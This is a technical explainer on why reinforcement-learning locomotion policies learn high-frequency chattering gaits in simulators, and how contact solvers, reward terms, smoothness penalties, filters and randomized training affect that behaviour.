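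Tsounis and colleagues have already used single-step comparisons to measure solver accuracy. They applied random torques to simulated robots and gave the same states to several solvers. For the two-legged robot BDX, the median error in the contact law was 0.0003 for Kamino, 0.022 for XPBD, which corrects positions directly, and 0.072 for MuJoCo Warp. For DR Legs, all three had errors above 0.3 in the hardest tenth of the steps. Even a solver designed to satisfy the exact law can therefore violate it on difficult steps, so the experiment should also log each solver's remaining error.

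#### What to log

The *oscillation spectrum* shows how strongly the robot shakes at each frequency. It should cover the policy's commands, the joint angles and the load on each foot, all recorded at every time step. Suppose the time step is 5 milliseconds, the policy acts every 20, and a foot alternates between loaded and unloaded at each time step. The foot would be in the same state every time the policy acts, so a log with one entry per control step would show a steady load. In a log of every time step, a peak at half the time-step rate (100 Hz here) points to the solver or the joint controller, while a peak at half the control rate (25 Hz) points to the policy.

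Normal and friction impulses should be recorded separately for each foot and each step, together with the foot's height and sliding velocity. These values show whether friction stays inside the friction cone and opposes the slide, and how much load the foot carries as it moves forward and backward.

*Travel per cycle* is the robot's speed divided by its shaking frequency. The two-step gait covers 2 millimetres per cycle at 0.2 m/s, half of it while the feet grip and half while they swing forward. The creep ratchet calculated for MuJoCo would cover about 0.012 millimetres per cycle at 100 Hz. Measuring such small distances requires averaging over many cycles.

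The solvers' equations predict different results depending on what drives the gait:

| What the gait relies on | Expected result of changing the solver |
|---|---|
| Feet that grip under load and return unloaded, as in the two-step gait | The spectrum and the travel per cycle hardly change. |
| A friction limit taken from the previous step | The robot reverses direction when the limit comes from the current load. |
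| A friction pyramid | Travel changes with a round cone. With the pyramid, it also depends on which way the robot faces. |
| Lift-off of sliding feet | Under the exact law, the loaded feet stay down and any hops caused by sliding disappear. |
| Creep | The drift stops without regularization, while the normal impulses stay almost the same. |

#### Has anyone run it?

Nobody appears to have tested whether a chattering gait, such as Bolt's or Solo's, survives a change of contact solver alone. Le Lidec and colleagues changed only the contact model, but they did not use a learned policy. Liu and colleagues used a learned policy and changed a single friction setting within MuJoCo, but their robot's gait did not chatter.

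Newton looks like a convenient place to try it, since Kamino, MuJoCo Warp and XPBD can share its robot models and collision detection. But these solvers also compute the joint forces, so switching between them changes more than contact. Kamino and XPBD track every body separately and hold the joints together with constraints, while MuJoCo Warp works with joint angles. The time steps may have to differ too. DR Legs walked in Kamino with steps of 1.25 milliseconds, but XPBD needed steps of 0.2 milliseconds and a gait played at half speed. Using a robot without closed loops would reduce these differences, and the single-step comparison would help to show how much of the remaining difference comes from contact.

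The open-source program by Le Lidec and colleagues would give a cleaner comparison because it already keeps everything but the contact model the same. Someone would need to add a learned policy and, for the fourth part, a way to train one in each solver. Training with an accurate solver is the slow step. On BDX, Kamino produced about 1/25 as many samples per second as MuJoCo Warp.

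## Why do optimizers arrive at chatter, and what keeps them from it?

A contact error leads to a strange gait only if the optimizer finds the error and the reward favours keeping it. Reinforcement learning makes both likely, because random exploration shakes the joints from the first trial and a reward for speed alone doesn't penalize shaking. Most engineers therefore try to prevent chatter by changing the reward, the controller or the training terrain rather than the contact solver.

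### Training starts with a shaking robot

Most learning algorithms explore by adding new random noise to the policy's output at each control step. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) trained simulated humanoids with noise of about 0.1 radians on each joint target. Two successive targets then typically differ by 0.14 radians, or 8 degrees, even when the policy's output before noise is constant. They argue that some of these rapid signals happen to earn a high reward, and that training then fits the policy to them.

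Noise drawn independently at each decision reverses a leg's direction of push far more often than it produces a full step of the leg. At 50 decisions a second, a leg that swings forward for a quarter of a second needs about 12 pushes in the same direction. Twelve random pushes all go the same way about once in 2,000 attempts, while two successive pushes go opposite ways half the time.

*Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that exploration noise makes light robots stutter early in training. The stutter quickly turns into high-frequency footsteps, which help the robots learn to stand and walk. Heavy robots explore less easily this way. If every length grows by a factor c, the joint stiffness needed to hold the robot up grows as c⁴, but the available motor torque grows only as c³, so the same random targets drive the motors to their limits.

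Noise at each control step can't be the whole explanation. Xie and colleagues also mention linear policies from 2018 that moved the legs at high frequency. Their training method perturbed the controller's parameters between trials and added no noise within a trial, so the reward must also have favoured fast motion.

### When the best command is an extreme one

Optimal control theory explains part of that preference. Suppose a command a can range from −1 to 1, and b is the amount by which one unit of command now raises the later reward. The best command maximizes

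b × a − cost(a)

If commands aren't penalized, the best command a is always 1 or −1, depending on the sign of b. Engineers call this *bang-bang control*. If the penalty is |a|, the best command is zero when b is small and extreme when b is large. If the penalty is a², the best command is b/2, limited to between −1 and 1, so it changes smoothly with b.

In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021), Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues modified four learning algorithms so that their policies chose only between the two extreme commands instead of from a continuous range. On most of the standard simulated tasks, including walking and running, these policies performed about as well as policies that could use the full range. The unrestricted policies also drifted towards the extremes during training, especially on the walker and the quadruped.

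A controller that uses only extreme commands may switch between them just a few times, as when it swings up a pendulum. It switches rapidly when the task calls for a moderate command, because alternating at every step produces a moderate average. In continuous time, the ideal solution may even switch infinitely often within a finite interval, which control theorists also call chattering, but a fixed control step limits the number of switches.

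The robot's inertia makes such switching harmless in simulation. Seyde and colleagues suggest that the body acts as a low-pass filter, smoothing jumps in the command. In the two-step gait, however, the contact force can change with every switch, so a policy that shakes the robot can change its grip while its body hardly moves.

Later humanoid experiments show the same incentive. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to smooth a Unitree G1's motion in Isaac Lab. The policy with the weakest smoothness penalty earned the highest reward for following speed commands, 39.0, against 27.5 to 37.2 for the others. It also exceeded the chosen limits on joint acceleration or command changes in 5 to 8 percent of steps, far more often than most of the others.

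### Following a speed favours small steps

Many locomotion rewards compare the body's speed with a commanded speed at every moment. A long step disturbs the body's speed, and a hop also disturbs its vertical speed. If the feet bear no load for a quarter of a second, the body has to start that interval moving up at 1.2 m/s. In the two-step gait with 5-millisecond time steps, it only has to move up at 2.5 cm/s. Shorter footsteps therefore keep the body steadier, and the speed reward doesn't limit how short they become.

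In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) observed that a policy trained to track velocity on the four-legged robot ANYmal favours many small steps because they keep the base from oscillating. Engineers therefore add a reward for the time each foot spends in the air, or for how high it lifts.

To discourage chatter, a reward for time in the air has to depend on the length of each swing, not just the total. A foot that swings for 250 milliseconds twice a second spends half its time in the air, and so does one that lifts for 20 milliseconds 25 times a second. If the reward at each landing is the duration of the last swing minus 0.2 seconds, the first foot gains 0.1 per second and the second loses 4.5.

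Rudin and colleagues removed the need for an air-time reward by changing the goal. Their robot had 6 seconds to reach a target position, and received the task reward only during the last second:

task reward = 1 / (1 + distance²)

The robot could vary its speed on the way without losing any of this reward, so its gait no longer had to keep the base steady. It took larger, smoother steps and used less torque at low speed. It also crossed gaps of up to 1.2 metres, compared with 0.15 metres for the policy trained on velocity.

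Along with the position goal, Rudin and colleagues still penalized joint acceleration, torque, collisions, abrupt commands and foot acceleration, so their result does not show that a position goal alone prevents chatter. When they gave the position reward throughout the episode instead of only at the end, the policy ran as fast as possible and moved too aggressively to risk running it on the real robot. The end-of-episode reward made training less stable, and the policy learned to walk in only one direction relative to the robot's body.

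### Deciding less often

Running several simulator time steps per policy decision keeps the policy from alternating its command every time step, and makes any remaining alternation larger and easier to see. The bob of the two-step gait grows with the square of the control step's length, from about 1 mm at 20 milliseconds to 2.5 cm at 100 milliseconds, where the chatter has become ordinary hopping.

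The slowest command rate is not always the best. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained five simulated bodies in PyBullet and varied how many times each command repeated. The walker and the hopper scored best without repeats, the ant with two repetitions, and the humanoid with three or four. The half-cheetah was not very sensitive to the number of repetitions. These scores measure reward, so the higher rates may have helped either balance or shaking.

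In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) measured oscillation on a real Franka robot arm. They trained reaching policies in simulation at four control rates and with many combinations of joint stiffness and damping. They counted a run as a jitter failure if the standard deviation of any joint's speed exceeded 0.04 rad/s during the last 2 seconds. Jitter failures fell from 21.8 percent of runs at 100 decisions a second to 5.0 percent at 10, with the sharpest drop between 50 and 20.

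Joints with high stiffness and high damping oscillated most. The joint controller was stable when it followed smooth commands, so the oscillation depended on the policy's reactions. Bronars and colleagues suggest that stiff joints turn small errors in the simulation into large torques, which push the arm into states that did not occur in the policy's training. The arm did not touch the ground, so a robot can shake this way without any contact error.

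### A joint that rings between decisions

Inside the simulator, a joint can also oscillate with no help from the policy. Suppose the engine computes the torque from the angle and speed at the start of each time step, then holds it for the whole step. For a joint with moment of inertia I, stiffness k_p and damping k_d, semi-implicit Euler is stable only if

k_p h² / I + 2 k_d h / I < 4

Beyond this limit, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the joint reverses direction at every time step until a torque limit or a collision stops the oscillation from growing. Running the policy less often cannot prevent this.

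For example, a thin lower leg weighing 150 g and 20 cm long has a moment of inertia of 0.002 kg·m² about the knee. With a stiffness of 55 N·m/rad and a damping of 0.8 N·m·s/rad, typical of a small quadruped, the left side is 2.2 for a 2.5 ms step and 4.7 for a 5 ms step. The knee is therefore steady with the shorter step and oscillates at 100 Hz with the longer one.

More damping makes this ringing worse, but more inertia reduces it. If the model includes a motor inertia of 0.005 kg·m², the left side falls to 1.3 at the longer step and the oscillation dies out. An engine can also avoid the instability by solving for the joint torque and the new velocity together.

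### What each penalty can detect

The common penalties measure different parts of a motion, and some cannot tell chatter from walking. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines three of them in a typical way:

penalty = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ × ‖joint acceleration‖² + 0.1 × ‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖² + 0.1 × foot slip

The middle term is the *action-rate penalty*, where a_t is the current command and a_{t−1} is the previous one. Foot slip is the horizontal motion of feet touching the ground.

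The table compares the terms for a robot with 30 cm legs moving at 1 m/s, with a control step of 20 milliseconds. The robot can trot, reversing each leg every 12 steps, or chatter, reversing each leg at every step. In both gaits, each foot carries load half the time and doesn't slip while loaded. The figures are for joints that follow their targets exactly, and they leave out the torque needed to swing the legs.

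| Penalty | Formula | Cost of chattering compared with trotting |
|---|---|---|
| Action rate | ‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖² | The same |
| Change in action rate | ‖a_t − 2a_{t−1} + a_{t−2}‖² | 12 times as high |
| Joint acceleration | ‖q̈‖² | 12 times as high |
| Torque | ‖τ‖² | The same |
| Foot slip | Horizontal motion during contact | Zero for both |

The action-rate penalty depends on how much each target changes per step, which is 0.067 radians in both gaits, whether the target keeps going or turns back. The second and third penalties increase when the target reverses. With the weights above, the acceleration penalty for each hip is about 0.028 per step in the chattering gait and 0.002 in the trot.

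The action-rate penalty is more useful with real joints than the table suggests. A joint controller produces torque in proportion to the gap between the target angle and the actual angle, so the target has to jump whenever the load changes. On a 12 kg quadruped with a joint stiffness of 55 N·m/rad, shifting a foot from no load to twice its usual load requires the knee target to jump by about 0.11 radians. The chattering gait needs that jump at every control step, and the penalty applies each time.

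The foot-slip penalty applies to gaits in which loaded feet skid, such as the hop from lift-off or the sideways shake that the RaiSim method turns into thrust. The two-step gait avoids the penalty by moving its feet only when they carry no load.

### Measured effects on smoothness

Xie and colleagues measured how much of a policy's command signal lay above 10 Hz, roughly the limit of human motor control. The policy controlled a humanoid in MuJoCo that imitated recorded human motions. It made 30 decisions a second, so its commands could oscillate at up to 15 Hz. The table gives the percentage of the signal's energy above 10 Hz, averaged over three training runs.

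| Training method | Walking | Backflip | Table-tennis footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 8.8 | 26.6 | 27.1 |
| Action-rate penalty, weight 0.1 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Action-rate penalty, weight 1 | 1.5 | Failed to learn | 0.5 |
| Lipschitz penalty | 9.5 | 33.5 | 21.0 |
| Jacobian penalty | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Jacobian penalty with a linear policy | 0.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

The strongest action-rate penalty gave the smoothest footwork but kept the robot from learning the backflip. No single penalty weight was best for all three motions, so engineers often tune it for each task.

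Panchal and colleagues compared a policy penalized only for its action rate with one also penalized for the change in action rate. The second policy's leg commands changed half as fast, and its leg acceleration averaged 16.8 rad/s², compared with 44.6 rad/s² for the first. This fits the calculation above, although the two policies came from different published set-ups and may have differed in other ways.

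Panchal and colleagues' method sets limits, which engineers can choose in physical units, instead of adding a smoothness penalty to the reward. A step that comes close to a limit counts as a possible end of the episode, so the policy may lose future reward. On the real G1 robot, the method cut the rate of change of arm commands by a factor of 2.5 compared with smoothness rewards, but left the rate for leg commands almost unchanged.

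The leg limits were deliberately loose to let the robot absorb shocks, allowing joint speeds of 10 rad/s and accelerations of 600 rad/s². The hips in the chattering example would stay within both limits, since they reach only 3.3 rad/s and about 330 rad/s². The method's separate rewards for foot clearance would do more to discourage that gait.

### Paying for energy

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, replaced most hand-designed penalties with one term for mechanical power, summed over the motors:

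energy reward = −(torque × joint speed)

The robot was a 12 kg Unitree A1 quadruped, trained in RaiSim with 100 decisions a second and four 2.5-millisecond time steps per decision. Each policy had one target speed. With the energy term, the simulated robot learned to walk at 0.375 m/s, trot at 0.9 m/s and bounce at 1.5 m/s, and the same gaits worked on the real robot.

Without the energy term, all three policies tapped their feet at high frequency, and the fastest one fell off the simulated terrain after 4 seconds. Fu, Kumar and colleagues considered the tapping inefficient, likely to burn out the motors and unsuitable for the real robot. They do not report its frequency or test whether it exploited the contact solver, but their result is still the clearest evidence that changing the reward alone can determine whether a policy taps or walks.

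The energy term also reduced torque, foot slip, joint speed and abrupt changes, although the reward had no terms for them. It therefore replaced several penalties that engineers would otherwise tune one by one.

However, the formula as written counts braking as recovered energy. A leg that speeds up and then brakes incurs no net penalty if no energy is lost in between, so the formula would not penalize a lossless version of the two-step gait. In Fu, Kumar and colleagues' simulation, tapping presumably lost energy through impacts, skidding or damping. Real motors also heat up while they brake, and a penalty on squared torque accounts for that heat better.

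### Filters and less sensitive policies

A low-pass filter smooths the command before it reaches the joints. The simplest kind mixes each new command with the previous output:

output = α × previous output + (1 − α) × new command

At 50 decisions a second, a smoothing filter with α = 0.8 shrinks a command that alternates at every step to a ninth of its size. But it also shrinks a normal 2 Hz leg swing by a third and delays it by almost 60 milliseconds. Xie and colleagues warn that such filters weaken a robot's response to disturbances and can spoil dynamic motions.

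A policy trained with the filter in place can recover the original shake by alternating its commands nine times as strongly, if the command limits leave enough room. A filter therefore works better with tight command limits or a penalty on the unfiltered command.

Other methods make the policy less sensitive to what it observes. A policy is *Lipschitz continuous* if a change in its input can change its output by at most a fixed multiple, L. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) enforces this by dividing each of the network's weight matrices by the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch an input. *DAMP* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, instead penalizes the policy's gradient during training:

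penalty = average of ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖²

Here π(a|s) is the probability density of command a in state s, and ∇ₛ measures how it changes with the state. For Gaussian exploration noise with standard deviation σ, the average equals ‖J‖²/σ², where the Jacobian J lists how much each command changes with each part of the state. Xie and colleagues penalize ‖J‖² directly.

In their table, the Lipschitz penalty barely smoothed the motion, but the comparison may have been unfair. They describe that penalty as ‖Jᵀ(a − mean command)‖², which averages σ²‖J‖², and σ² is 0.01 with their noise. If they used the formula as written, giving both penalties the same weight made the Lipschitz one a hundred times weaker. In Panchal and colleagues' tests, a Lipschitz penalty did reduce the rate of change of leg commands, from 12.0 to 8.8 rad/s.

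Both penalties mainly stop a policy from magnifying small differences, such as sensor noise. When a gait already shakes, joint speeds reverse and contact sensors switch on and off. These differences are large, so even a policy with a low L could react to them and keep the gait shaking.

### Random friction and rough ground

Engineers vary the simulation's parameters during training so that a policy doesn't depend on one exact simulation. Fu, Kumar and colleagues varied the friction coefficient between 0.6 and 1.2 for regular gaits and between 0.05 and 4.5 for rough terrain. They also varied the robot's mass, balance and motor strength.

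Varying the friction coefficient μ discourages gaits that need a particular amount of grip. It does little against the two-step gait, because that gait needs almost no traction at constant speed on level ground and because the solver applies the same per-step rule at every value of μ. To target chatter, an engineer would have to vary the time step, contact softness or motor delay.

Rough ground discourages chatter more directly, because a foot that barely leaves the floor catches on bumps. Fu, Kumar and colleagues trained even their regular gaits on slightly uneven terrain. When they used flat ground, all ten training runs produced unnatural, unstable gaits despite the energy term. Those gaits were tilted, but the researchers do not report any chatter. Uneven ground also made the robot lift its feet higher without a separate reward.

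Varying the simulation during training does not always prevent chatter either. Bronars and colleagues varied the arm's simulated parameters by 10 percent, but the stiff, heavily damped joints still oscillated on the real arm.

### A reference motion leaves room for jitter

Rewarding a robot for copying a recorded motion rules out most strange gaits, much as the spring-mass guidance did for Bolt and Solo, but it doesn't remove small, rapid movements around the recorded path. The humanoid in Xie and colleagues' experiments copied human motion, but without smoothing, more than a quarter of its command signal during the backflip and the footwork was above 10 Hz. They note that such signals can make the feet chatter on the ground.

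*Athena-WBC* (2026) found the same on a much larger scale. It trained a policy to make a humanoid follow recorded motions and compared it with an existing policy, SONIC-Base, on 4,319 clips. Without smoothing, the new policy's commands contained more high-frequency energy on 4,309 of the clips.

*Athena-WBC* also tested two smoothing methods, CAPS and a variant called Grad-CAPS. CAPS limits how much commands differ between successive steps and between similar states. It gave the most accurate tracking, but it brought high-frequency energy below SONIC-Base's level in only 584 clips. Grad-CAPS suppressed fast changes more reliably, so the best setting depends on whether the robot needs accuracy or smoothness more.

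Jitter in learned controllers does not always have a single dominant frequency that would make it easy to spot. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that the controllers' commands can contain moderate oscillation across the whole spectrum, so its smoothness measure averages all frequencies, weighted by their strength. A policy can therefore be jittery even if its log shows no sharp peak at the control rate.

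### Fix the reward or fix the solver?

Penalties take little compute and discourage any rapid shaking, regardless of why it earns reward. They even work against the two-step gait, which a more exact solver would still allow. Their main drawback is that they leave the contact error in place, so a policy can still exploit it with smooth movements, such as a slow diagonal slide under a friction pyramid. The shaking may also return when the task changes. Panchal and colleagues point out that on harder terrain the task reward can outweigh a fixed smoothness penalty, so the motion gradually becomes rougher.

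Penalties can also suppress useful fast motion, as the failed backflip shows. The problem would be worst for small robots that actually travel by vibrating, since a strong acceleration penalty in the simulator would rule out the gait that suits them.

Repairing the simulator removes the false advantage and leaves legitimate fast motion alone. Cheney's team did this for their drifting soft robots by changing the damping and the time step. But more accurate simulation is slower, by a factor of about 25 in the case of Kamino. Xie and colleagues' Jacobian penalty, one of the slower smoothing methods, took about three times the computation, because each training iteration was 1.5 times slower and training needed almost twice as many iterations. Their linear policy avoided most of that extra computation.

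To save compute, researchers can train in the fast solver with moderate penalties and then test the finished policy in an accurate one. Penalties can hide an error, so it also makes sense to train one policy without them. If that policy chatters, the solver-swap test can show whether the contact solver is responsible.

### When precautions get in the way of learning

Each precaution makes some motions less rewarding, including some that the robot needs while it learns. Seyde and colleagues showed this on tasks that reward the robot only once it has nearly succeeded. When they also penalized commands, the ordinary policies saved effort instead of exploring and ended with a score of zero. Policies limited to extreme commands could not save effort, so they kept exploring and solved the tasks. On a quadruped with more frequent rewards, penalties made the commands smoother but lowered the task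 score, and the gait became only slightly more robust.

Panchal and colleagues found a similar effect with their limits. When the warning zone began at 70 percent of a limit, the policy scored 35.0 for following speed commands. When it began earlier, at 50 percent, training collapsed, the score fell to 27.5, and the robot moved less smoothly, breaking the limits far more often.

*Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) describes a compromise of this kind on a Unitree Go2 quadruped. Training kept the usual smoothness rewards and added the paper's own smoothing method at a tenth of its earlier strength, so that the robot would learn efficiently.

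Morgenstein and colleagues extend the argument to realism in general. Accurate motor limits, delays and joint friction help a policy work on the real robot, but they can prevent it from finding a good gait. Too much random variation also makes a policy overly cautious. Their own evidence comes from one robot, the humanoid Apollo, and they don't compare their results with ordinary training.

Apollo's first policy was trained in a simplified version of Isaac Lab with soft joints and no delays, joint friction, torque limits, or speed limits. A second policy then learned to imitate the resulting motion in a carefully tuned MuJoCo model, and that policy controlled the real robot. Reda and colleagues describe a more gradual method with the same goal, which starts training with strong motors and slowly lowers their torque limits.

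Training in two stages offers some protection against chatter, because the motion has to work under a second contact solver and with realistic motors. But the first simulator has few of the limits that discourage shaking, and the second policy earns reward for copying the first one's motion, including any chatter. If the first gait chatters, the engineer has to remove the chatter before using that gait as the reference.
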